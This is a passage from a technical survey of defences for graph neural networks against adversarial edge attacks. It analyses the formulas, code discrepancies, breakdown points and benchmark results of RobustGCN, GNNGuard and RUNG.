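| A | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

A GCN would return 0.6. RobustGCN returns −0.23, because B's high variance removes most of its influence. If B had the same mean but a variance of 0.1, the result would be 0.54. The weights don't depend on the distance between the two means.

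The receiver's variance is 0.030. B's variance is twenty times A's, but B contributes less than half as much to the receiver's variance because the squared weight falls faster than the variance rises. If both senders had a variance of 2.0, the receiver's variance would drop to 0.018. A node with very uncertain neighbours can therefore seem more certain than one with reliable neighbours, although its mean shrinks too. Unlike the Soft Median, RobustGCN does not rescale the weights to a fixed total, so reducing B's influence does not increase A's.

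### Sampling and the KL penalty

After the last layer, RobustGCN draws a random vector from each node's distribution,

$$z = \mu + \varepsilon\sqrt{\sigma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The usual softmax and cross-entropy loss follow. Writing the draw in this form (the reparameterization trick) lets gradients reach both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If a labelled node has a high final variance, some draws land in the wrong class, so the loss favours low variances for such nodes. The paper uses the same draw to predict labels, which means that an uncertain node's predicted class can change from one run to the next.

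A second loss term penalises the difference between each node's first-layer distribution and a standard normal distribution. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one coordinate equals

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma - 1 - \ln\sigma\right).$$

This term is smallest at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ and grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Without it, the network could set all variances to zero and become an ordinary GCN. A third term penalises large first-layer weights. The code that Zhu and colleagues released has separate settings for the two penalties and for $\gamma$.

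None of these terms refers to attacks, and training never marks an edge as false. If attacked nodes have high variances, that must be a by-product of learning to classify.

### Where the code departs from the paper

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the original code and the version in the *DeepRobust* (2020) software library agree with each other but differ slightly from the published formulas.

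In the paper, a layer aggregates first and then applies the learned matrices and activations. The code applies the matrices and activations first, then the variance weights, and aggregates last. Taken literally, the paper describes a two-layer network that aggregates only once, because its first layer uses only a node's own features. In the code, every layer ends with an aggregation, so a two-layer RobustGCN aggregates twice, like a GCN. The code also adds a tiny constant to the variance before taking the square root.

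### The original experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested RobustGCN on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with 20 training labels per class and 1,000 test nodes, averaging over ten runs. The only baselines were GCN and GAT, neither of which is a defence method. All models had two layers. The GCN had 32 hidden units, and RobustGCN also had 32, split into 16 for means and 16 for variances.

| Clean accuracy | GCN | GAT | RobustGCN |
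|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Citeseer | 70.9% | 72.5% | 71.2% |
| PubMed | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.1% |

The global test added random false edges before training, numbering from 10% to 100% of the genuine edges. The local tests used two attacks on test nodes with more than ten neighbours, or on a random tenth of these nodes for PubMed. RL-S2V, which chooses edge changes by reinforcement learning, altered the targets' own edges after training. Nettack altered the graph before training, in a direct and an indirect version.

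RobustGCN was more accurate than both baselines under every attack on all three graphs. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the exact margins are unavailable. Direct Nettack quickly lowered the accuracy of all three models. The curves stop at five changed edges because accuracy beyond that point was too low to be useful.

These local tests were mild for the number of false edges used. A target with eleven neighbours has twelve clean inputs, counting its own vector, so five false edges make up at most 29% of its inputs. Chen and colleagues later used the same budgets to attack nodes, many of which had only one or two neighbours. Nettack was again a transfer attack.

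A separate experiment on Cora varied $\gamma$ while adding random edges, up to half the number of genuine ones. Positive values gave better accuracy than $\gamma = 0$, which switches the weights off, and the gap widened as the noise increased. Accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was too large, probably because the weights also blocked messages from genuine neighbours. This is good evidence that the weights help against random edges. No such comparison exists for Nettack or RL-S2V, so RobustGCN's lead under those attacks could come from the sampling or the penalties instead.

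### Do attacked nodes acquire high variance?

Attackers tend to connect nodes from different communities, and Zhu and colleagues designed RobustGCN on the hypothesis that these abnormal links would raise the attacked node's variance. The node would then send weaker messages, which would keep the damage from spreading. To test the hypothesis, they measured the average first-layer variance of Nettack's targets, which rose with the number of changed edges on all three graphs.

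The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) says it has been verified that attacked nodes have higher variances than normal ones. *DeepRobust* calls this an assumption, and that caution is justified because the plot shows only attacked nodes. The model was also retrained on each altered graph, which may have raised variances for all nodes.

The formulas give little reason to expect a false edge to raise a node's variance. According to the paper, a node's first-layer variance depends only on its features and on $W_\sigma$. A false edge changes neither, so this variance can rise only if retraining changes $W_\sigma$. In an evasion attack, which involves no retraining, it would stay the same.

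In the code, edges affect the first-layer variance, but the formula for $\sigma_v$ contains no means. A neighbour that contradicts all the others therefore has the same effect on it as one that agrees with them, if the two have equal variances and degrees. The effect does depend on how many links the new neighbour has. If a target and its four neighbours all have the same variance and $d = 5$, connecting the target to an equally uncertain node that had one link raises the target's variance by 8%, while connecting it to one that had four links lowers it by 6%. Nettack often picks nodes with few links, which could explain part of the rise in the plot.

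The rise is also small. The plot's vertical axis runs from 0.14 to 0.26, and at $\gamma = 1$ these variances give weights of 0.87 and 0.77. An attack that raised a node's variance across this whole range would weaken its typical message by only about 11%, though individual coordinates may change more.

A larger rise in variance would still not help the target of a direct attack. The target's variance controls the weight of the messages it sends, but its prediction depends on the messages it receives, and the false ones come from ordinary nodes that the attacker has linked to it. A high variance can even harm the target by reducing the weight of the genuine message it sends itself through its self-loop. Variance-based weighting suits indirect attacks better, because their damage has to pass through corrupted neighbours.

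### One sender is enough to break it

Zhu and colleagues prove nothing about breakdown, but the answer follows from the formulas. The derivation below is not in their paper.

Suppose an attacker can add one sender with any features while the trained network stays fixed. The sender contributes its mean times $\exp(-\gamma\sigma_u)$ to the target, up to the degree weight, where $\sigma_u$ is its variance. The attacker needs features that make some coordinate of $xW_\sigma$ negative and the same coordinate of $xW_\mu$ positive. Such features practically always exist because the two matrices are learned separately. In that coordinate, ReLU sets the variance to zero, so the weight is 1. Scaling up the features increases the mean proportionally but leaves the variance at zero, so the contribution is unbounded. The breakdown point is therefore the same as that of mean aggregation, the lowest possible.

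The running example shows how much would depend on the predicted variance. Suppose each value is the difference between a node's scores for classes A and B, and the five clean senders have zero variance. The false sender has the value −6, and all six senders have equal degree weights.

| Variance of the false sender | Result at γ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
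| 2 | 0.70 |

The node stays in class A only if the false sender's variance exceeds that of the clean senders by at least $\ln(6/5) \approx 0.18$, which is more than the variance plot's full range of 0.12. For a false value of −6,000, the difference must be 7.1. The median is 0.95 in both cases and requires no prediction about which sender is false.

A real attacker can only choose among existing nodes, but one who knows the model can compute every candidate's mean and variance and pick a node with a harmful mean and a low variance. In a citation graph, a typical paper from another subject area may be enough, because the paper itself is ordinary and only the link to it is false.

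### RobustGCN as a baseline

Later tests found that RobustGCN offers little protection. Its certificate score on Cora ML was below the undefended GCN's, and under Nettack it improved on the GCN by much less than the median did.

Researchers still use RobustGCN as a baseline. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) compared it with nine other models on eight graphs. The paper's own method, also called GJDNet, splits node vectors into several subspaces and filters out neighbours with unusual similarity scores in each. The comparison used Min-Max, a global attack that changes edges to maximise the classification loss. The table shows accuracy, averaged over ten runs, before the attack and after it changed 25% of the edges.

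| Graph | GCN | Points lost | RobustGCN | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3% → 73.9% | 9.4 | 84.2% → 74.5% | 9.7 |
| Citeseer | 72.3% → 67.7% | 4.6 | 72.7% → 68.2% | 4.5 |
| PubMed | 85.9% → 62.5% | 23.4 | 86.0% → 62.7% | 23.3 |
| Amazon Photo | 86.7% → 64.5% | 22.2 | 92.9% → 71.4% | 21.5 |
| Cornell | 34.2% → 30.1% | 4.1 | 38.8% → 31.2% | 7.7 |
| Texas | 46.4% → 41.6% | 4.9 | 55.2% → 48.0% | 7.2 |
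| Wisconsin | 40.5% → 36.5% | 3.9 | 44.6% → 41.3% | 3.3 |
| Actor | 26.1% → 25.0% | 1.2 | 26.8% → 25.5% | 1.3 |

Under attack, RobustGCN loses almost exactly as much accuracy as the GCN on the three citation graphs. On Amazon Photo, a graph of products that customers buy together, it leads the GCN by seven points under attack, but it already leads by six on the clean graph. The GCN's accuracy on that clean graph is unusually low compared with GAT's 93.8%. In the last four graphs, linked nodes usually belong to different classes, and on two of them RobustGCN loses clearly more accuracy than the GCN.

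Other defences were more effective against this attack. On PubMed, SimPGCN kept 77.1% accuracy and GJDNet 68.0%, compared with 62.7% for RobustGCN. Cui and colleagues also ran Nettack on Cora, where both GCN and RobustGCN scores fell sharply once the attacker changed more than two edges per target.

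## GNNGuard and similarity-based weighting

GNNGuard weights each neighbour by how closely its vector resembles the receiver's, whereas RobustGCN gives a neighbour the same variance-based weight whichever node receives its message. *GNNGUARD* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) presents the method as an add-on for any message-passing network. In each layer, it changes only the edge weights.

The idea of weighting edges by similarity comes from a pattern in earlier attacks. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) examined the edges around an attacked node and found that the attack had added every edge whose endpoints shared no features. The paper's Jaccard method deletes edges between dissimilar nodes once, before training. GNNGuard instead compares nodes in every layer, using their current hidden vectors.

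### The published layer

Each layer first computes the cosine similarity between the vector of node $u$ and that of each neighbour $v$:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert}.$$

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The layer then turns the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

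The sum runs over $u$'s neighbours, and $n$ is the number of those with nonzero similarity to $u$. A node's similarity to itself is always 1, so it can't be used to decide how much weight the node's own vector should get. The formula therefore fixes the self-weight at an equal share.

The next step removes suspicious edges. The weights $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ usually differ because each node normalises over its own neighbourhood. A small learned function takes both weights and returns a number between 0 and 1, and the layer sets the edge's weight to zero if this number is below 0.5.

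Removing many edges in a single layer can make training unstable, so the last step mixes in the weights from the layer before:

$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{k}.$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the weight after pruning, and $\beta$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that is zero in the first layer. This memory partly undoes the pruning. If $\beta$ is 0.5 in the second layer, a neighbour with a weight of 0.23 in the first layer still has a weight of 0.11 in the second, even if the second layer prunes it.

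### The released code is closer to a simple filter

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the GNNGuard paper with the released code and found several differences. The code disables the learned pruning. Before normalising, it instead drops every edge with a cosine similarity below 0.1. After adding the self-weight, it replaces every nonzero weight $x$ by $e^x$. It then applies the memory and the GCN's usual degree normalisation. During training, no gradient flows through the similarities or the steps that turn them into weights.

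One practical reason for leaving out the learned pruning may be that ordinary backpropagation cannot train the function behind it. The yes-or-no pruning decision is a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The exponential has a large effect. For a node with three similar neighbours and one dissimilar one, the table gives each input's share of the total weight in the first layer, before any learned pruning or degree normalisation.

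| Input | Similarity | Plain average | Published formula | Released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The node itself | – | 20% | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| Neighbour 1 | 0.90 | 20% | 29.4% | 26.6% |
| Neighbour 2 | 0.80 | 20% | 26.1% | 25.5% |
| Neighbour 3 | 0.70 | 20% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Neighbour 4 | 0.05 | 20% | 1.6% | 0% |

Both versions practically eliminate the fourth neighbour, but the code's weights for the remaining inputs are almost equal. The normalised weights lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.72, and with several neighbours the exponentials are much closer together.

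An attacker could exploit this by raising a false neighbour's similarity above the cut-off. If the fourth neighbour had a similarity of 0.12 instead of 0.05, the published formula would give it 3.8% of the weight, while the code would give it 16.4%, not far below the 20% of a plain average. Nearly all the protection in the code comes from the cut-off, because a false neighbour that gets past it counts almost as much as a genuine one.

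Other versions simplify the method further. The graph-learning library AutoGL and the robustness benchmark GRB both keep the 0.1 cut-off and the exponential, but leave learned pruning off by default. Neither they nor GreatX use the memory, though AutoGL's code contains it as a disabled line. Results for "GNNGuard" can therefore describe noticeably different models.

The released code also requires more computation than the GNNGuard paper describes. Zhang and Zitnik state that computation grows linearly with the number of edges, since only linked nodes need comparing. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) points out that the code compares every pair of nodes, which makes it impractical for large graphs, and provides a version that computes similarities only along edges.

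### Comparing neighbours with the node or with one another

Median-type estimators compare a node's inputs with one another, so they need most of those inputs to be genuine. GNNGuard compares each input with the node's own vector, so it does not need a genuine majority.

Suppose a node and its two genuine neighbours all have the vector (1, 0), and an attacker links the node to five others with the vector (0, 1). The false neighbours have zero similarity to the node, so GNNGuard removes all five and returns (1, 0). The element-wise median of the eight inputs is instead (0, 1), the attacker's vector. GNNGuard's advantage over the median matters most for nodes with only one or two neighbours.

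GNNGuard does worse when the node's own features are misleading. Suppose a paper about subject A uses mostly the vocabulary of subject B, which gives it the vector (0.2, 1). Its four genuine neighbours each have the vector (1, 0), and the attacker adds one false neighbour with the vector (0, 1). The prediction is A if the first coordinate of the aggregate is larger, and B otherwise.

| Aggregation | Weight of the false neighbour | Result | Class |
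|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 17% | (0.70, 0.33) | A |
| Element-wise median | – | (1, 0) | A |
| GNNGuard, published formula | 46% | (0.40, 0.63) | B |
| GNNGuard, released code | 24% | (0.64, 0.40) | A |

The published formula gives the false neighbour five times the weight of a genuine one, because the false neighbour resembles the node and the genuine ones do not. Even a plain average does better. The nearly equal weights in the released code limit the damage here, although they weaken the defence in the earlier example. (These results again leave out learned pruning and degree normalisation.)

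If all of a node's neighbours fall below the cut-off, the layer uses only the node's own vector, so the prediction can only be as good as that node's features.

Similarity also distinguishes false edges from genuine ones better on some graphs than on others. *EdgePruner* (2023) plotted the cosine similarity of genuine and false edges after a poisoning attack on six graphs. On Cora, Citeseer and two co-author networks, the false edges were concentrated at low similarities. On two graphs of Amazon products, they were spread more widely, which makes them harder to distinguish. The attack targeted a different kind of graph model and was not designed to evade a similarity filter.

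### One long vector breaks the average

Zhang and Zitnik do not prove any results about breakdown, and the NeurIPS meta-review lists the lack of theoretical guarantees as a limitation. The breakdown point follows from the formula for cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of both vectors, so making a neighbour's vector a thousand times longer does not change its similarity or its weight.

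Take a node and three neighbours that all have the vector (1, 0), and let the attacker add a neighbour at $L \cdot (0.6,\, 0.8)$. Its similarity to the node is 0.6 for every length $L$, so the published formula always gives it a weight of

$$\frac{3\text{ + }1}{5}\cdot\frac{0.6}{3 + 0.6} \approx 0.133.$$

The aggregate is then about $(0.87 + 0.08L,\; 0.107L)$. For $L = 1$ this is (0.95, 0.11), which is still clearly class A. For $L = 100$ it is (8.9, 10.7), which is class B. Since one corrupted input can make the output grow without limit, GNNGuard has the same breakdown point as the mean. The cut-off in the code does not change this, because a vector passes if it lies within about 84 degrees of the node's own. The Soft Median avoids this by measuring distance, which grows with length.

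The binary word features of Cora and Citeseer rule out such extreme vectors. Suppose the target paper uses $a$ of the words, the false neighbour uses $k$, and they share $m$. The neighbour's vector has length $\sqrt k$ and its similarity to the target is $m/\sqrt{ak}$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{ak}}\cdot\sqrt{k} = \frac{m}{\sqrt a} \le \sqrt a,$$

since the papers cannot share more words than the target has. In the published formula, a neighbour's influence before normalisation is the product of its similarity and its length, so it can never exceed the length of the target's own vector. A paper with many more words has a longer vector but a correspondingly lower similarity. With the code's cut-off at 0.1, a neighbour can have at most $100a$ words, so its vector is at most ten times as long as the target's.

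This argument covers only binary features in the first layer, because continuous features and the second layer's hidden vectors have no such built-in limit. This gap matters most if an attacker can add nodes and choose their features.

### The original experiments

Zhang and Zitnik added GNNGuard to five GNNs (GCN, GAT, GIN, JK-Net and GraphSAINT). They tested it only against poisoning attacks, on Cora, Citeseer, a version of the arXiv graph with 31,971 papers, and Disease Pathway, a network of 22,552 interacting human proteins.

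In the direct attack, Nettack had a budget equal to the target's degree. In the indirect influence attack, it changed the edges of five of the target's neighbours, with a budget for each neighbour equal to that neighbour's degree. Both attacks used 40 correctly classified targets, chosen as in the local tests of the Soft Median. The global attack was Metattack with a budget of 20% of all edges. The results are averages over five runs.

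The next table shows the accuracy of the GCN under attack, with the best of three rival defences (Jaccard, SVD and RobustGCN) for comparison.

| Attack | Graph | No defence | Best rival | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Cora | 25.0% | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Direct | Citeseer | 17.5% | 61.5% | 72.0% |
| Direct | arXiv subset | 23.5% | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Direct | Disease Pathway | 21.5% | 39.5% | 43.0% |
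| Influence | Cora | 41.0% | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| Influence | Citeseer | 43.5% | 67.5% | 74.5% |
| Influence | arXiv subset | 54.5% | 62.0% | 72.5% |
| Influence | Disease Pathway | 47.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| Metattack | Cora | 57.8% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Metattack | Citeseer | 60.1% | 66.8% | 68.1% |
| Metattack | arXiv subset | 41.0% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Metattack | Disease Pathway | 48.7% | 52.8% | 53.9% |

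GNNGuard's advantage is largest in the direct attack, where it beats the best competing method by an average of 15.3 points across five networks and four graphs. The lead is about nine points in the influence attack. It is small under Metattack, and the paper's claim that GNNGuard wins in 19 of 20 settings does not match its detailed results, which show 17 wins.

The paper also claims that GNNGuard restores accuracy to about its level before the attack. For the two targeted attacks, this claim compares accuracy on different sets of nodes. The GCN's clean accuracy of 82.6% on Cora is for the whole test set, but the 40 targets were all classified correctly before the attack. The 70.5% accuracy with GNNGuard should therefore be compared with something close to 100%. The different node sets also explain why JK-Net with GNNGuard scores 86.5% on Citeseer under the influence attack but only 72.7%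 on the clean graph.

The Disease Pathway results are weaker than they look because Zhang and Zitnik turned the task into ten balanced yes-or-no questions, so guessing would give 50%. With GNNGuard, the GCN reaches 53.9% under Metattack and falls below 50% in the direct attack.

GNNGuard helps more as the global attack gets stronger. When the attack changes 5% of the edges in Cora, the GCN's accuracy is 77.1% without GNNGuard and 77.6% with it. At 25%, accuracy is 53.1% without it and 72.9% with it. On clean graphs, GNNGuard lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 points for any network tested.

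An ablation on the arXiv subset with direct Nettack suggests that pruning matters more than memory. The GCN's accuracy falls from 42.5% to 35.0% without pruning and to 40.5% without memory, and removing pruning also hurts the other four networks more. Since the released code replaces learned pruning with a fixed cut-off, it is unclear whether this experiment removed the learned pruning or the cut-off.

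### Graphs with dissimilar neighbours

In graphs where linked nodes usually differ, pruning edges by feature similarity would remove genuine ones. Zhang and Zitnik adapted GNNGuard to such graphs by comparing counts of the small subgraph patterns around each node instead of its features. On a synthetic graph whose classes were defined by these structural roles, this raised GIN's accuracy under direct Nettack from 45.0% to 77.5%. The method still needs a similarity measure that suits the graph.

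### What the attacker knew

None of the published experiments used an attacker who knew about GNNGuard. Nettack and Metattack were transfer attacks from a linearised GCN, and they tend to add the kind of edge that GNNGuard removes.

A NeurIPS reviewer considered this the paper's main weakness and suggested several stronger tests. The attacker could add a term to Metattack's loss that favours edges between similar nodes, or compute the gradients through GNNGuard's own weights. An attacker who can change features could also make a false neighbour resemble the target. During the review, the two researchers tried a version of the first idea and reported that GNNGuard still outperformed the other defences. On Cora, however, their modified attack damaged an undefended network less than ordinary Metattack did. Mujkanovic and colleagues later attacked GNNGuard with full knowledge of its design and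 found it less robust than the original results suggested.

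## RUNG and the bias of median-type estimators

RUNG (robust unbiased aggregation) gives a neighbour less weight the further its vector is from the node's own, and no weight beyond a fixed distance. GNNGuard's released code also has a cut-off, but RUNG's weights come from an explicit estimation problem. Hou, Feng and colleagues derived them in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023, presented at NeurIPS in 2024) after noticing that the best existing defences failed in a similar way under adaptive attack.

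### The retest

Hou and colleagues ran adaptive local evasion attacks on Cora ML and Citeseer, largely following the method that Mujkanovic and colleagues had used in 2022. They used PGD to compute the false edges on each defended model. For comparison, they included a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each node from its own features alone, so false edges cannot affect it. The table gives accuracy on the targeted Cora ML nodes, with the attack budget as a share of the target's degree.

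| Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 14.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Soft Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| TWIRLS | 83.3% | 71.3% | 60.7% | 36.0% | 20.7% | 12.0% |

The Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN defences all improved clearly on the GCN, and by similar amounts. As the attack budget grew, all three fell below the MLP, so beyond that point a user would do better to discard the graph.

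The evidence for including ElasticGNN in this group is weaker, because the team did not know how to attack it adaptively and tested it only with edges from attacks on other models.

Because the scores were similar, Hou and colleagues looked for a common principle, but similar scores are weak evidence for one. In their later, larger comparison, GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from a low-rank approximation, reached 61.9% at a 50% budget and 42.7% at 100%. HANG, a network modelled on physical dynamics, reached 60.1% and 39.5%. Neither method belongs to the family described next.

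### Aggregation as a minimisation problem

An aggregation can be written as the solution of a minimisation problem. Given the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it returns the point $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho\left(\lVert z - x_i\rVert\right),$$

where the penalty $\rho$ grows with the distance $y$ between the output and an input. The slope $\rho'(y)$ measures how strongly an input at distance $y$ pulls the output towards itself, and at the minimum the pulls cancel out.

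With the squared penalty, $\rho(y) = y^2$, the pull is $2y$ and the solution is the mean. The pull of a false input therefore grows in proportion to its distance.

With the absolute penalty, $\rho(y) = y$, the pull is always 1. For single numbers the solution is the median, and for vectors it is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs. An extreme outlier pulls no harder than a mild one, but its pull never falls to zero, so the shift grows with the number of outliers. In the running example, four false edges move the median from 1.00 to 0.80.

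Hou and colleagues call this shift "estimation bias" and compare it with a known effect of the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients. The penalty is meant to remove small coefficients, but it also shrinks large ones by a constant amount. In the simplest case, a threshold of 0.5 turns a coefficient of 10 into 9.5.

TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, both from 2021, apply the absolute penalty to a whole graph. Apart from details of the degree scaling, they minimise an objective of the form

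$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\rho\left(\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert\right) + \lambda\sum_{i}\left\lVert f_i - f_i^{(0)}\right\rVert^2.$$

The first sum makes linked nodes similar, and the second keeps each node's vector $f_i$ close to its starting value $f_i^{(0)}$. TWIRLS uses $\rho(y) = y$ and solves the problem by repeated weighted averaging. ElasticGNN adds a squared penalty to the absolute one, can also penalise each coordinate separately, and uses a different solver. Xiaorui Liu, one of RUNG's authors, was first author of the ElasticGNN paper.

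The Soft Median fits this family less well. Hou and colleagues include it because it approximates the element-wise median, which minimises the absolute penalty in each coordinate. But its final weights fall exponentially with distance, so an input's influence fades as it moves farther away. In the running example, four false edges move the Soft Median at $T = 1$ only to 0.97.

Another plausible explanation for its collapse in the retest is that the estimator passed its breakdown point. Accuracy drops from 46.7% at a budget of 100% to 8.0% at 150%, and between these budgets the false inputs of a typical target become the majority. This drop seems to fit a breakdown better than a steadily growing bias.

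### The minimax concave penalty

RUNG replaces the absolute penalty with one that levels off. Statisticians developed the minimax concave penalty (MCP) to reduce the lasso's bias:

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma,\\[6pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma.\end{cases}$$

Its pull is $1 - y/\gamma$ up to the cut-off $\gamma$ and zero beyond it. It behaves like the absolute penalty for small differences and approaches it everywhere as $\gamma$ grows.

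The table compares the three penalties for a near neighbour at distance 0.2 and a distant one at 7, with $\gamma = 3$. The last two columns give each neighbour's weight, $\rho'(y)/(2y)$, in the network's weighted average.

| Penalty | Pull, near | Pull, distant | Weight, near | Weight, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.40 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.07 |
| MCP | 0.93 | 0 | 2.33 | 0 |

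In the running example, the value that minimises the MCP with $\gamma = 3$ stays at exactly 1.00 with one to four false edges and jumps to −6 with the fifth. There are then five genuine and five false values, but the false ones are identical and the genuine ones vary slightly, so −6 gives the lower total penalty.

### How the penalty becomes a network layer

The MCP is not convex, so the objective can have several local minima, and standard solvers for it are too slow to use as network layers. Hou and colleagues instead use iteratively reweighted least squares, which replaces the problem with a sequence of weighted averages.

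At each step the method takes the current difference $y_{ij}$ across every edge and replaces the penalty with a quadratic curve. The curve touches the penalty at $y_{ij}$ and lies on or above it everywhere else, so lowering the sum of the curves cannot raise the true objective. The curve's coefficient becomes the edge's weight:

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{2y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\right).$$

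(One formula in the main text omits the factor 1/2, while the appendix includes it. Omitting it has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.)

Ordinary gradient descent on the quadratic needs a step size, and a safe one depends on the graph and changes at every step. Small steps converge slowly, and large ones can diverge. Newton's method needs no such choice, but it would have to invert a matrix with one row per node. RUNG keeps only a diagonal approximation of that matrix, which is trivial to invert. The update for node $i$ is then

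$$f_i^{(k+1)} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{f_j^{(k)}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}} + \lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\displaystyle\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{d_i} + \lambda}.$$

Each update is one layer of the network. An MLP first computes $f_i^{(0)}$ from the node's features, and ten of these layers follow, with no learned matrices between them. APPNP has the same design, and the formula reduces exactly to APPNP's with the squared penalty.

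The convergence theorem guarantees that the objective never increases from one layer to the next on any graph. It requires a weight that does not increase with $y$, which holds for the formula above. The printed theorem has the opposite condition, "non-decreasing", but its proof and the lemma behind it show that "non-increasing" is intended. The theorem does not guarantee that the layers reach the best solution, and it gives no bound on how far an attacker can move that solution.

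### Accuracy under adaptive attack

The team also tested RUNG-ℓ1, the same network with the absolute penalty, to isolate the effect of the penalty. TWIRLS-T is a variant of TWIRLS that drops edges beyond a threshold. The attacks are again local.

| Graph and model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML, TWIRLS-T | 82.0% | 70.7% | 62.7% | 54.7% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
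| Cora ML, RUNG-ℓ1 | 84.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 53.3% | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| Cora ML, RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Citeseer, MLP | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Citeseer, TWIRLS-T | 76.0% | 70.7% | 68.7% | 62.0% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| Citeseer, RUNG-ℓ1 | 80.0% | 75.3% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 26.0% |
| Citeseer, RUNG | 77.3% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

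At a budget of 200%, changing only the penalty raises accuracy from 14.0% to 69.3% on Cora ML and from 26.0% to 61.3% on Citeseer. TWIRLS-T also does much better than plain TWIRLS at this budget, which suggests that the cut-off accounts for much of the gain.

RUNG's advantage is less clear at small budgets. On Citeseer, RUNG-ℓ1 beats RUNG by four to five points at 20% and 50%, so the claim that RUNG improves on all baselines across budgets does not hold for this test. The samples are also small. Most of the averages are multiples of 1/150, so each of the five data splits probably has 30 targets, and RUNG's accuracy on Cora ML varies by 5 to 11 points between splits.

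At budgets of 100% and above, RUNG also scores two to eight points lower than the MLP on both graphs. Its score drops far less than those of the other defences, but at these budgets the graph no longer helps.

RUNG can cope with a majority of false inputs because it compares each neighbour with the node itself, as GNNGuard does. False neighbours further than $\gamma$ from the node get no weight, however many there are. Both methods are less reliable when the node's own features are misleading.

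Global attacks give a smoother picture. The budget here is a share of all edges.

| Model | Cora ML, clean | 10% | 40% | Citeseer, clean | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| GCN | 85.0% | 69.6% | 48.4% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 41.2% |
| Soft Median | 85.0% | 75.5% | 58.1% | 74.6% | 64.4% | 51.9% |
| TWIRLS | 84.2% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 66.4% | 51.8% |
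| RUNG-ℓ1 | 85.8% | 74.3% | 59.8% | 75.5% | 65.9% | 53.9% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 75.7% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 69.8% | 65.3% |

On Cora ML, RUNG and the Soft Median are practically equal at a budget of 10%, and RUNG pulls ahead only at larger budgets. On Citeseer, RUNG leads by more than three points at 10% and by more than eleven at 40%. Its clean accuracy is about one point lower than that of RUNG-ℓ1.

RUNG looks much more robust under transfer attacks than under adaptive ones. When the perturbed edges are computed on a GCN and transferred to RUNG, its accuracy at a 40% budget is 77.9% on Cora ML and 74.1% on Citeseer, 13 and 9 points higher than under the adaptive attack. The transferred edges barely affect RUNG on Citeseer, where its clean accuracy is 74.3%.

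RUNG's advantage at large budgets also appeared in other settings. In a poisoning attack on 40% of Citeseer's edges, RUNG kept 69.7% accuracy and the Soft Median kept 51.2%. On the arXiv graph, after PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges, RUNG scored 61.2%, the Soft Median 50.1% and the GCN 41.8%. At 1%, RUNG and the Soft Median were level.

In a graph injection attack on Citeseer, the attacker added 100 new nodes with many links. RUNG's accuracy fell by 24.6 points, from 75.7% to 51.1%, but stayed well above that of the Soft Median, which fell to 38.9%, and GNNGuard, which fell to 34.7%.

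### Choosing the cut-off and the architecture

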